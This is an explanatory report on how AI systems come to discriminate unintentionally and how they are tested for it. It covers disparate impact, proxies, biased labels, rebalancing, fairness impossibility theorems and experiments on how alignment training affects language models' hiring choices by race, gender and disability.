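# Testing AI Systems for Unintended Discrimination After Training

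## What unintended discrimination is and how training tries to prevent it

An AI system discriminates unintentionally when it treats one group of people worse than another without anyone intending it to. Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, pick welfare claims for investigation, set prices and predict who will need hospital care. The people harmed often belong to a protected group, which is a group defined by a trait that the law forbids discriminating on, such as race, sex, age or disability. Developers try to prevent this harm through choices about how they train a system, and both they and outsiders can test the finished system for it.

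Most of these systems get their rules from examples. A developer collects past cases, each with its inputs (such as the contents of a job application) and a recorded answer (hired or not). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a few dozen in a simple scoring model to billions in a language model. Training repeatedly runs the formula on the examples, compares its predictions with the recorded answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, rather than a person, sets how much a degree or a gap in employment counts, and any pattern in the records that helps prediction tends to end up in those weights.

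Some of those patterns are unwanted. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes a hiring model trained on several years of records in which the successful candidates were mostly white men. The model learns to use proxies, which are permitted pieces of information that reveal group membership, and filters out women and ethnic minority applicants. A welfare model can go wrong similarly. Suppose caseworkers spent years checking claims from one district more closely than the rest. They will have found more errors there, partly because they looked harder, and a model trained on their findings will score that postcode as risky. If most of the district's residents belong to one minority, the model will direct investigators to members of that minority, even though ethnicity was never an input.

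Too little data about a group can cause harm even when the records contain no prejudice. Leslie and colleagues point out that a diagnostic model may perform poorly for patients whose group barely appears in the medical dataset. Language models can also discriminate because of associations they learn while predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. The workbook gives an invented example of a customer-service chatbot that produces racist and sexist replies when a customer's name suggests a particular group.

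### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group. An employer who fires a woman because she is a woman commits disparate treatment. Disparate impact, or adverse impact, means that a rule or system does not mention group but produces substantially worse results for one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires everybody shorter than five feet ten. The policy does not mention sex, but far more women than men lose their jobs. In British law, these are called direct and indirect discrimination.

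Learned proxies are hard to place in either category. The hiring model above doesn't need a field for sex or race, which suggests disparate impact, but Leslie and colleagues use it to illustrate adverse treatment based on protected characteristics. Some philosophers put the extreme case, a proxy that matches a group exactly, in a separate category because the decision-maker never refers to the group but still disadvantages all of its members and no one else.

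People also disagree over whether unequal results are wrong in themselves. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks a decision is discrimination, strictly speaking, only if the decision-maker has the person's trait in mind. If any unequal effect were enough, he argues, a state that failed to raise funding for middle schools would be discriminating, since disadvantaged groups would suffer most. He still accepts that a legislature may have good practical reasons to prohibit some unequal effects. Deborah Hellman thinks the effects themselves can be wrong. If past discrimination kept a minority out of good schools, she argues, an employer who selects on educational attainment adds to that injustice and becomes implicated in it. Sophia Moreau sees the fault as closer to negligence, because the decision-maker failed to give the losing group's interests the same weight as everyone else's. These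 views don't imply that every unequal result is wrong. A fire department with a real need for tall firefighters may be able to justify a height rule, and philosophers differ only on whether the rule then counts as justified discrimination or as no discrimination at all.

In the United States, this dispute is also a legal one. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces disparate-impact liability to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, on the ground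 that such liability practically forces employers to balance their workforce by race. It also describes a "near insurmountable presumption" against any employer whose results differ between groups. That description is hard to reconcile with the defence the law allows. The National Law Review explains that federal guidelines set out how employers can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is nonetheless related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

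Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, takes the opposite side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks the central issue with any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. In her view, this matters more with AI because an automated screen can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The executive order directs agencies and leaves the 1991 statute in place.

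The disagreement affects what counts as a finding. People who count only disparate treatment as discrimination will want to know whether changing a name changes the decision, while those who also count disparate impact will want the overall results for each group, whatever caused them.

### Safeguards during training

A training safeguard is any step that developers take before or during training to prevent bias. Five are common:

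- Leaving out group labels: developers delete race, sex and similar fields from the inputs, so that the model cannot use them directly.
- Rebalancing or reweighting examples: developers add cases from a scarce group, or make some cases count for more, so that errors on that group cost the model as much as errors on others, or so that group and outcome no longer go together in the data.
- Filtering harmful text: a word list or a separate classifier removes abusive and demeaning passages before a language model trains on the rest.
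- Fairness constraints: developers change the goal of training, so that the procedure minimises a gap between groups as well as prediction error.
- Alignment training: developers train a language model further on instructions, sample answers and ratings of its own answers, which shifts it towards replies that people judge helpful and acceptable.

A fairness constraint is the easiest of these to write down. Ordinary training looks for the settings that make the prediction error as small as possible. A simple constrained version minimises

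prediction error + λ × |favourable rate of group A − favourable rate of group B|

where λ (lambda) is a number that the developers choose. At zero, only accuracy counts. As λ rises, the procedure accepts more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. The developers must also decide which gap goes into the formula, and that turns out to matter a good deal.

Alignment training applies only to language models. Researchers call a language model a base model before this training, when it merely continues text, and an instruction-tuned model afterward.

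Each safeguard blocks only some of the ways a group difference can enter a model, so developers who have used all five still need to measure what the system does.

### Measuring a difference between groups

A hypothetical welfare office uses a model to flag some claims for investigation and approve the rest for payment. One hundred people from each of two groups have applied. Some of the claims contain an error and should be flagged.

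| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Claims with a real error | 20 | 40 |
| Claims without an error | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged, with a real error | 12 | 18 |
| Flagged, without an error | 8 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 70 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here the favourable decision is payment without investigation, so the rate is 80% for group A (80 of 100) and 70% for group B (70 of 100).

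The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B, it is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. Under US guidance on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny. Group B's ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the model flagged 37 or more of its members. The EEOC is moving to rescind this guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for taking effect. The EEOC says other agencies could continue applying the guidelines.

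The false positive rate is the share of people the model flags among those who should not be flagged. Group A has 80 such people, and the model flags 8 of them (10%). In group B, it flags 12 of 60 (20%).

The false discovery rate is the share of the people the model flagged who should not have been flagged. That is 8 of 20 in group A and 12 of 30 in group B, or 40% in both.

So the same decisions look acceptable on the impact ratio, perfectly even on the false discovery rate, and bad on the false positive rate. Investigators who open flagged files find blameless claimants equally often in both groups, but a blameless claimant in group B is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* concludes that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing one test does not prove a system is fair.

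Completing the table also poses a practical problem, because someone must know which claims contain errors. An office that investigates only the flagged claims can work out its false discovery rate but not its false positive rate, because it never learns how many of the other claims were sound.

Researchers can get decisions to compare in several ways. In a paired test, they submit two cases that are identical except for details that signal a person's group, such as a name, and compare the results. In an indirect test, they look at how a model responds to words or a dialect associated with a group, without openly asking it to judge that group. In an outcome audit, they compare the recorded decisions of a system in use across groups. In a field trial, a system handles real cases for a limited time so that its owners can see the results before committing to it.

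### From fictitious résumés to software bugs

Paired testing is much older than the AI systems this report covers. By 1970, British researchers were sending employers matched applications from fictitious candidates, a method known as correspondence testing. In the same decade, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered audits of how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. Some later audits used live testers. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study of car dealers by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman in which 38 testers, dressed similarly and using a common script, bargained at about 150 dealerships. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

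No two live testers are identical apart from race, and testers who know the purpose of a study may behave in ways that confirm it. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal*, avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and within each pair, one was randomly assigned a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in Chicago what race each suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify the names as Black, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

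Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The gap was about as large as the effect of eight additional years of experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.50% to 10.79%, but for Black-sounding names only from 6.19% to 6.70%, a rise that chance could easily explain. The results revealed very little about individual employers. About 88% of the advertisements showed equal treatment, nearly always because no applicant got a callback. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the design's limits: it measured callbacks rather than job offers, some employers may not have inferred race from a name, and many people find work through acquaintances without answering an advertisement.

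To measure discrimination by particular employers, researchers had to apply to each one many times. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, against an overall contact rate of 24%. The averages obscured large differences between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, and the average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

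Kline and colleagues then applied the false discovery rate to companies instead of claimants, flagging a company when they concluded that it discriminates against Black applicants. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of flags should be wrong. Twenty-three companies met it, of which about one would be flagged by mistake.

The impact ratio handles the two résumé experiments quite differently. If a callback counts as the favourable decision, the 2004 figures give 6.45 ÷ 9.65, or about 0.67, well under the 0.8 line. The later study's contact rates, 23.0% and 25.1%, give about 0.92, which would attract no attention at all, although in a sample of that size the difference is far beyond what chance could produce. A ratio that looks healthy can therefore coexist with clear disparate treatment. The experiments matter for AI in another way as well, since human choices of this kind fill the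 records from which a hiring model learns. (Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between their companies, because the gaps varied little with the vendor behind the hiring website.)

Testing for discrimination expanded from employers to programs in the following decade. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) argued that unfair effects are a new kind of bug, which programmers should look for as rigorously as they look for security and privacy bugs. They defined an association bug as a strong statistical link between a program's output and a protected group, in a meaningful subset of users, with no legitimate factor to explain it.

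FairTest, a toolkit built by Tramèr and colleagues, works from data on real users. The developer names the outputs to check, the protected traits and any factors that might justify a difference, and the software picks a suitable statistic. It then splits the users into smaller and smaller subsets, choosing each split to strengthen the link between the output and a protected trait, and reports the subsets where the link is strongest. Checking subsets matters because overall figures can mislead. In Berkeley's 1973 admissions figures, women seemed to fare worse overall, but individual departments showed no bias or a bias the other way. Tramèr and colleagues also ran FairTest on a model that predicted hospital visits from past insurance claims. The model was accurate overall, but its errors fell disproportionately on elderly patients, especially those with certain existing conditions. An insurer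 that used the model to set premiums might have overcharged these patients without knowing.

FairTest assumes an honest developer who has, or can obtain, data on users' group membership, which developers have often deleted as a safeguard. It also finds bugs but does not prescribe how to fix them.

It relies on real users because of a case that a paired test could easily miss. The office supply retailer Staples often gave online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Its pricing program did not use income data, but poorer customers tended to live farther from such stores and so paid more. A tester who invented a rich customer and a poor customer with the same address would have seen the same price for both.

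## Why well-chosen training examples cannot guarantee fair results

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explains how results like the Staples price gap arise without ill will and what US employment law can do about them. Developers choose which data to collect, which inputs to build from the data and how to label the cases. Each choice can carry past inequality into a model, even one that never uses a protected trait. Careful choices reduce this risk but cannot remove it, for several reasons, some of which would apply even if every training example were accurate.

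### Proxies

Suppose a lender trains a model on equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B and never shows it anyone's group. The model does see which of two areas an applicant lives in. It approves 70% of applicants from area 1 and 40% from area 2. In group A, 80% of people live in area 1, while in group B only 20% do. The approval rates are then:

Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

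The impact ratio is 46 ÷ 64, or about 0.72, which is below the 0.8 line. Yet within each area the model approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap of 18 percentage points is the product of the difference in where the groups live (60 points) and the difference in approval rates between the areas (30 points). Adding more examples from group B would change neither difference, as long as the new records resembled the old ones. As with Staples, a paired test that changed only the applicant's name would find no difference in treatment.

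The lender could delete the area, but other inputs, such as the applicant's school or journey to work, may reveal it. Researchers call these overlaps redundant encodings, and Jiang and Nachum (2019) cite them in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* as the reason ignoring group labels is largely ineffective. Deleting every input that correlates with group could also remove information needed to judge who will repay. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or how relevant an input must be to justify keeping it anyway.

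Barocas and Selbst relate the difficulty to a tension between two theories of antidiscrimination law. Under the anticlassification theory, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by group, while under the antisubordination theory, it should stop practices that keep a group in a lower position. A lender must look at group membership to correct for the effect of area, which fits antisubordination much better than anticlassification.

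### Labels that are less accurate for one group

Training treats the labels in its examples as correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, and names the labels as a key limitation of its analysis. Researchers want to know who reoffends, but they can observe only whom the authorities catch. The paper cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people with no recorded reoffense have therefore probably reoffended, and if police catch one group's offenders more often, the records will exaggerate the difference between groups.

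Uneven checking by welfare caseworkers distorts records. Suppose 20% of claims in each of two districts contain an error, and caseworkers find 90% of the errors in the first district but only half in the second. The records will show error rates of 18% and 10%. A model that learns those rates perfectly will treat the first district as nearly twice as risky, and it will pass any accuracy check against the same records. More records from the same caseworkers would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the false difference.

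Bad labels also limit what testing can detect. False positive rates calculated from these records will reflect the caseworkers' mistakes. Selection rates and paired tests avoid this problem because neither uses the labels.

### Balancing and the causes behind the data

Rebalancing looks like a more direct remedy, since it removes the link between group and outcome from the training data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when it succeeds. They analysed joint balancing, in which developers give each case the weight

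P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome together)

where P is a share of the training data. In the earlier welfare example, 20 of group A's 100 claims and 40 of group B's contained an error. The formula gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75 to the claims with errors, and of about 0.88 and 1.17 to the sound ones. After weighting, errors make up 30% of each group's claims.

Schrouff and colleagues split a model's inputs into parts by their causal links. One part, which can be called group-free, has causal links to the outcome but none to the group. If this part is independent of group among people with the same outcome in the original data, balancing makes it independent of group overall. A model that relies on it then satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates). In the welfare office, the group-free part would have to look the same in both groups among claims with errors, and also among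 claims without errors. Balancing works under this condition because it gives both groups the same mix of outcomes, so inputs that look the same within each outcome also look the same overall.

The proof assumes that developers have direct access to the group-free part. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually don't, and must try to isolate it with an algorithm.

The condition also promises less than it seems to, because it secures parity in the balanced data. Suppose the group-free part is a single warning sign that appears on 80% of claims with errors and 10% of sound claims, in both groups, and the model flags every claim that shows it. In the balanced data the model flags 31% of each group. Among the real applicants it flags 24% of group A and 38% of group B, because group B's real claims contain errors twice as often. (The false positive rate, at least, is 10% for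 both.)

In other structures, balancing cannot produce parity even in the balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which the input depends on both group and outcome. Suppose two groups of applicants are the same size, half of each group is qualified, and the model's only input is whether an applicant has a recommendation. Everyone who is qualified or belongs to group 1 gets one. The data are already balanced, so balancing changes nothing. Of the four equally common kinds of applicant, three have a recommendation, and two of those three are qualified. The most accurate model therefore gives people with a recommendation a score of 2/3 and everyone else a score of 0. Everyone in group 1 has a recommendation, so that group's average score is 2/3. Only half of the other group has one, so its average is 1/3, even though the labels are correct and the groups are equally qualified.

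Balancing outcomes alone can create an imbalance between groups. If a quarter of cases have the favourable outcome, and group 1 supplies all of those and a third of the rest, then group 1 makes up half of the data. When developers weight the two outcomes equally, group 1's weighted share rises to two thirds.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are skilled, and a firm hires all of them, plus the half of group 1's unskilled applicants who have connections. In the firm's records, skill is unrelated to group. But everyone hired from group 2 is skilled, compared with only two thirds of those hired from group 1, and joint balancing gives extra weight to the people hired from group 2. In the balanced data, about 63% of group 2 is skilled, compared with 42% of group 1. If developers then constrain scores to be independent of group, they push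 the model to discard real information about skill. Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing can create false links of this kind, and advise against using it by default. They argue that developers should first work out what causes what in their data, but this is difficult for a firm that has only old hiring records.

### A population in use that differs from the training data

A model that is fair to the people in its training data may be unfair to the people it is used on. The lending model above had an impact ratio of 0.72 in a city where 80% of one group and 20% of the other lived in area 1. If the lender uses the same model, without retraining it, in a more segregated city where the shares are 95% and 5%, the ratio falls to about 0.61. In a well-mixed city with shares of 55% and 45%, the ratio rises to about 0.95, which would not raise concern.

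Schrouff and colleagues identify conditions under which a model trained on balanced data keeps the same average error when the population changes. The group-free part of the inputs must contain everything in them that helps predict the outcome, and it must be independent of group among people with the same outcome. Their proof covers only changes in how strongly group and outcome are associated, with everything else held fixed. It would not cover a new benefit rule that changed what an honest claim looks like. Even where the proof applies, selection rates can move apart while average error stays the same.

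### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

Unlike the previous problems, this one can arise without any defect in the data or change in the population. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that people rated high-risk went on to reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that the first practically follows from the second when the groups reoffend at different rates.

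Her argument needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who really have the property that the model looks for, such as an error in their claim.
- TPR, the true positive rate: among people with the property, the share whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the same share among people without the property.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: among the people whom the model flags, the share who have the property. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.

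In a group of N people, the model rightly flags N × p × TPR and wrongly flags N × (1−p) × FPR. The number of wrong flags divided by the number of right ones is therefore (1−p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR). By the definition of PPV, the same ratio is (1−PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first factor can differ between them. With base rates of 20% and 40%, as in the welfare office, that factor is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so group B's false positive rate must be about 2.7 times as high. The office can choose which measure to leave unequal:

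| | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Group B, if TPR and PPV match | 60% | 26.7% | 60% |
| Group B, if FPR and PPV match | 22.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Group B, if TPR and FPR match | 60% | 10% | 80% |

All three can be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly (leaving aside a useless model that flags nobody it should).

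In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. She calculated that equalizing false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She suggests it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. But that means applying different rules to people because of their race, which is disparate treatment.

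*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the property being predicted. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three can hold only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

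The proof can be compressed into a few lines. Call the average score of people with the property y, and that of people without it x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1−p) × x

which rearranges to x × (1−p) = p × (1−y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Nothing in the argument depends on how anyone produced the scores. It applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to an algorithm, and to a model trained on any data whatsoever. Rebalancing doesn't help, because it equalises base rates in the training set while the theorem concerns the people whom the model scores.

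Demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their flag rates match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model flags people with and without the property equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that developers who require parity in flag rate, TPR and FPR must then use a random classifier. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the point to a model's inputs, concluding that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome removes everything that helps prediction.

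### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but they do not imply that improving one measure always makes another worse. In the original welfare example, PPV was 60% for both groups, and the groups differed by 15 points in TPR and 10 points in FPR. Suppose the office gets a better model, with a TPR and a PPV of 90% for both groups. The formula gives false positive rates of 2.5% for group A and 6.7% for group B. The gap in TPR has disappeared, the gap in FPR has more than halved, and PPV has risen for both groups.

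Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put this into a general equation. It holds for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. A weighted sum of the calibration gap and the two gaps in average scores equals

the model's mean squared error × the difference in a group's share between people with and without the property

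In the welfare office, group B files 67% of the claims with errors and 43% of the sound ones, a difference of 24 points. Halving the squared error halves the total unfairness. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the equation, so the total can be small even when individual gaps are large.

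Near-equality is also easier to achieve than equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need measures to match exactly and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points. In mathematical analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that nearly matched on false negatives, false positives and PPV, even with moderately different base rates. The improved welfare model, with its gap of about 4 points, would pass at a tolerance of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so the two papers differ mainly over how large a gap is acceptable. Bell and colleagues have the stronger position for practical purposes, but they show only that nearly equal models exist, so a developer still has to measure whether a particular model is one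 of them.

Base rates may change if people alter their behaviour in response to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that, when people do this, a rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, even when the groups face quite different costs. This result would be of little help to a lender whose applicants cannot change the relevant facts about themselves.

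### Guarantees for reweighting

Few advocates of better training data think it is enough alone. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, want regulators to cap the risk in a developer's mix of training data, much as they cap risk at banks, but accept that even strong data governance cannot eliminate that risk. The strongest theoretical case for curation comes from proofs that reweighting training examples can produce a fair model under stated assumptions. Amsterdam later used this method on a welfare model.

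Jiang and Nachum start with biased labels. They assume that a fair label exists for every case, and that the person who recorded the labels was trying to be accurate but had a bias. More precisely, the recorded labels are as close as possible to the fair ones, given the amount of bias in them. (They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) Under this assumption, the fair probability of each label is proportional to

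recorded probability × exp(λ × c)

where c expresses how a case counts towards the chosen fairness measure and λ is the strength of the correction. Developers do not know λ, so they find it by trial. They train a model, measure the gap, give more weight to favourable examples from the group that the model selects too rarely and less to its unfavourable ones, and train again.

Training on the biased labels with the right weights is mathematically equivalent to training on the fair labels, though for a slightly different mix of people. This is a strong result because nobody ever sees the fair labels. Weighting also leaves the records unchanged, which matters because Jiang and Nachum, citing Barocas and Selbst, warn that altering labels could legally count as training on falsified data.

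They also proved that the model approaches the fair labels as the data grow, if it is flexible enough and the labels vary smoothly with the inputs. The guaranteed rate is slow, with an error bound proportional to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound would take about 17 million times as much data, although the rate improves if the inputs actually vary along only a few dimensions. Practical results can be much better than the bound, but they are uneven. On held-out data, reweighting cut the gap in error rates from 0.24 to 0.07 on COMPAS records, but only from 0.112 to 0.110 on a German credit dataset.

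By contrast, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, assume that all labels are correct. Their method weights the examples so that favourable and unfavourable outcomes count equally within every group. In the welfare office, a claim with an error would get a weight of 5 in group A and 2.5 in group B, while a sound claim would get 1.25 in group A and about 1.67 in group B. They proved that, with these weights, the average score of people with the favourable outcome and the average score of people without it add up to 1 in every group on the training data. The proof assumes that the groups' data are independent of each other and that the model's weighted errors average zero.

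Two groups can have the same sum of average scores even when the averages themselves differ. In one group, people who should be accepted could average 0.8 and people who should be turned down 0.2, while in another the averages could be 0.6 and 0.4. The guarantee would hold for both groups, even though people who should be turned down score twice as high on average in the second group as in the first.

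A developer has to know whether the labels are right before choosing between these methods. Testing the model's outputs cannot show this, so the developer needs new evidence, such as a careful investigation of randomly chosen claims. The other assumptions concern the finished system, and developers can check them only by testing it: whether training found suitable weights, whether the model was flexible enough, whether equality on the training data carries over to new people, and whether equal average scores lead to equal decisions.

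The last of these matters because a score becomes a decision only when someone applies a cut-off. Yu and colleagues tried their method on records of 30,000 credit card clients, divided into four groups by sex and age. On held-out clients, the largest gap between groups in the average scores of those who did not default fell from 0.08 to 0.02. But in the decisions, the largest gap in true positive rates rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and accuracy fell from 81% to 69%. Checking only the average scores would have suggested that the correction had worked.

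## Experiments that change the training data or the training stage

Researchers can also study safeguards by changing one part of training, keeping everything else the same, and measuring bias in the resulting models. The experiments below change the stage at which training stops, the examples in the data, or the source of the data.

### Hiring decisions before and after alignment training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared the hiring choices of 20 instruction-tuned language models and nine base models. For each of 177 US occupations, they generated 100 fictitious candidates, taking education, experience and skills from public labour statistics. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A block near the top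 of the résumé explicitly stated all three. They then gave each model 400 pairs of candidates per occupation, or 70,800 in all, and the model chose one candidate from each pair by answering "1" or "2".

The two candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as group, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects. It assumes that

log of the odds of choosing candidate 1 over candidate 2 = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates)

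with one weight for each characteristic. The instruction-tuned models had an average weight of 0.119 on being female. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, a woman would beat a man with an identical résumé about 53 times in 100. Black candidates had an advantage of 8% over otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates a disadvantage of 6%. For comparison, experiments with human employers have found 32% fewer positive responses for Black applicants, 41% fewer for disabled applicants and 4% more for women.

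To isolate the effect of alignment training, Wang and colleagues matched ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions. (One match is loose, because it sets Llama 3.3 against the base version of Llama 3.1.) The weights in these pairs were:

| Weight on | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
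| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| General skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment training causes the group effects. This is right in the sense that something in the later training must explain most of the difference within pairs, but the lower half of the table makes it doubtful that alignment training taught the models a new bias. Base models hardly responded to qualifications either. The regression explained almost none of their choices, while for instruction-tuned models it scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no explanatory power. A model that chose candidates at random would put no weight on disability or on a degree, so the small group effects in base models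 may show only that these models could not do the task.

In this kind of regression, all the weights grow if a model begins to choose less randomly, even if the factors' relative importance stays the same. Dividing by the weight on education removes this effect. In the base models, disability counted against a candidate as much as losing 1.6 years of education. After alignment training, it counted as much as losing 0.9 years. The disability penalty also shrank relative to each of the other four qualifications. The advantage for women grew slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3 years of education, and the advantage for Black candidates grew from 0.9 to 1.0.

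If alignment training had multiplied every weight by four, roughly the average factor for the qualifications, the weight on disability would have been −0.14 instead of the actual −0.09. Compared with that benchmark, alignment training moved the weights in favour of all three groups.

An applicant may reasonably care more about the unadjusted figures. Based on the weights in the table, a base model chose a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical rival 49.1% of the time, and an instruction-tuned model did so 47.8% of the time. Employers would use an instruction-tuned model, and disability does affect which candidate that model chooses. Alignment training therefore increased disparate treatment in practice, but the experiment cannot show whether that training added a bias or let associations from earlier training influence decisions for the first time.

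Averages also hide a greater disadvantage for disabled candidates with no work experience, whose résumés left out the whole section describing their skills. With instruction-tuned models, the disadvantage grew from about 7% to about 11% when candidates had no work experience.

### Disability in the alignment data

To find out why disability differed from the other two traits, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample whose training data are fully open. Its alignment data contain about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295 concern safety. They used a language model to count the safety examples that dealt with each trait, and checked samples of its classifications against human judgements. Disability appeared in 4.6%, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider for examples about how people see or treat the group, where disability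 had 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. For examples that argued for the group's equal standing, disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

Wang and colleagues also measured how a group label affects calculations inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. They changed one label on the first candidate's résumé, for example from not disabled to disabled, and recorded how far the numbers at each layer moved towards the answer "1". They then subtracted the base model's result from the instruction-tuned model's. At the final layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, alignment training changed the label's effect by +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability.

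These results are only weak evidence that alignment data taught the model to favour the groups the data discuss most. The counts cover only the safety examples, about 5% of the alignment data, and a comparison of three traits in one model family leaves room for many other explanations. Race had more examples about treatment than gender did, yet women had the larger advantage across the instruction-tuned models. A direct test would add examples about disability, repeat the alignment training and run the hiring task again, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

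Their design is also limited because most applicants don't state their race at the top of a résumé. Alignment data include examples about the fair treatment of groups mentioned explicitly, so a model may respond differently to a stated race than to a name that only suggests one.

### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

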